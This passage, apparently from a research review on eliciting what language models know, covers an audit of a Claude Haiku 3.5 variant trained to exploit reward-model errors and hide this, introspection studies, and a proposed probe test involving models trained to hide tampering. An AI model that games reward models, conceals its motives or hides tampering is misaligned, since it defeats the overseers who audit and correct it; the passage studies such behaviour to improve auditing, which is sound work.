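In another test, an AI auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented study of errors in reward models, which score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those errors and hide this. With the verbalizer, the auditor could discover this motive without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools.

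However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights also contained what the model had learned about the study. Some of the knowledge in its descriptions may have come from those weights rather than from the hidden state, much as a probe can learn a task from its labels. Giving the same verbalizer hidden states from a model without the hidden motive would help to distinguish these sources. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits of the model but not the reward-model errors behind them.

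The descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has read. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't do the same for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones that matter for elicitation. They also warn that the verbalizer could draw its own inferences and may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

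### Whether models can simply be asked

A model can say whether the diamond is still in the vault without examining itself, because the question is about the vault, but it is hard to know whether the answer is honest. If we ask whether that answer matches what the model has worked out internally, the model needs introspection, meaning accurate reports about its own internal states.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the representation of a known concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model what it noticed. Models could sometimes detect the addition and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

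A correct report doesn't prove introspection. Adding the concept "bread" to a model's activations can make the word "bread" more likely, so the model could name it without detecting anything unusual. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no case that met Lindsey's strict criteria. It also cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which large open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying the concept. This ability would be useful as an alarm, but it wouldn't recover what a model knows.

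The wording of the question also matters. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information in the model's responses about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the model still identified the concepts poorly.

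In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December, repeating the experiments on many models and testing explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of the apparent success and generally undermine the case for introspection. The question remains open because the strongest candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't examine.

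Models also lack some basic knowledge about themselves. In quick experiments reported in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), leading models without a system prompt often didn't know which version they were, and recent ones underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar capability scores. Variengien suggests that such answers may come more from text about earlier models than from the models' own experience. For now, a model's claim to have reported everything it knows is weak evidence that it has.

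### What a stronger model would have to show

Findings about weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% as expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings include models abandoning correct answers when challenged, and the weakened ones include the reversal curse. Some of the gaps described earlier are therefore probably smaller in current models. That is little evidence of progress on the SmartVault problem, because a model can improve on questions people can check without becoming more open about the ones they can't.

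A good test needs questions that the people training the probe would get wrong but whose answers someone else knows. Researchers could simulate the vault and record where the diamond is, but show only the video to the people labelling the scenes. They would then train a probe on simple scenes and test it on complicated ones that fool people.

They would have to report results separately for the scenes that fool people. Suppose people judge 900 of 1,000 complicated scenes correctly. A perfect human simulator would be 90% accurate overall but wrong about all 100 scenes that people misjudge.

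| Result on the scenes that fool people | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The probe is right, and does better than the model's answers and output scores | The hopeful view holds in this case |
| The probe gives the same wrong answers as people | The probe has learned what people would believe |
| The probe does no better than chance, but one trained on the right answers to other complicated scenes succeeds | The knowledge is readable, but training on simple scenes doesn't find it |
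| Both probes do no better than chance | The model may lack the knowledge, or store it in a form that linear probes can't read |

The second and third results would count against relying on probes trained on easy questions. The last would show little unless researchers first established that the model can predict the faked videos accurately. Otherwise, there may be no knowledge to find.

Success on one model would also be limited evidence about the next. The evidence would be stronger if the same method, with its layer and threshold fixed in advance, kept working on increasingly capable models, including some trained to hide the tampering. If it failed more often as the models improved, that would be strong evidence against the hopeful view, even if the probes still did well on questions that people can check.
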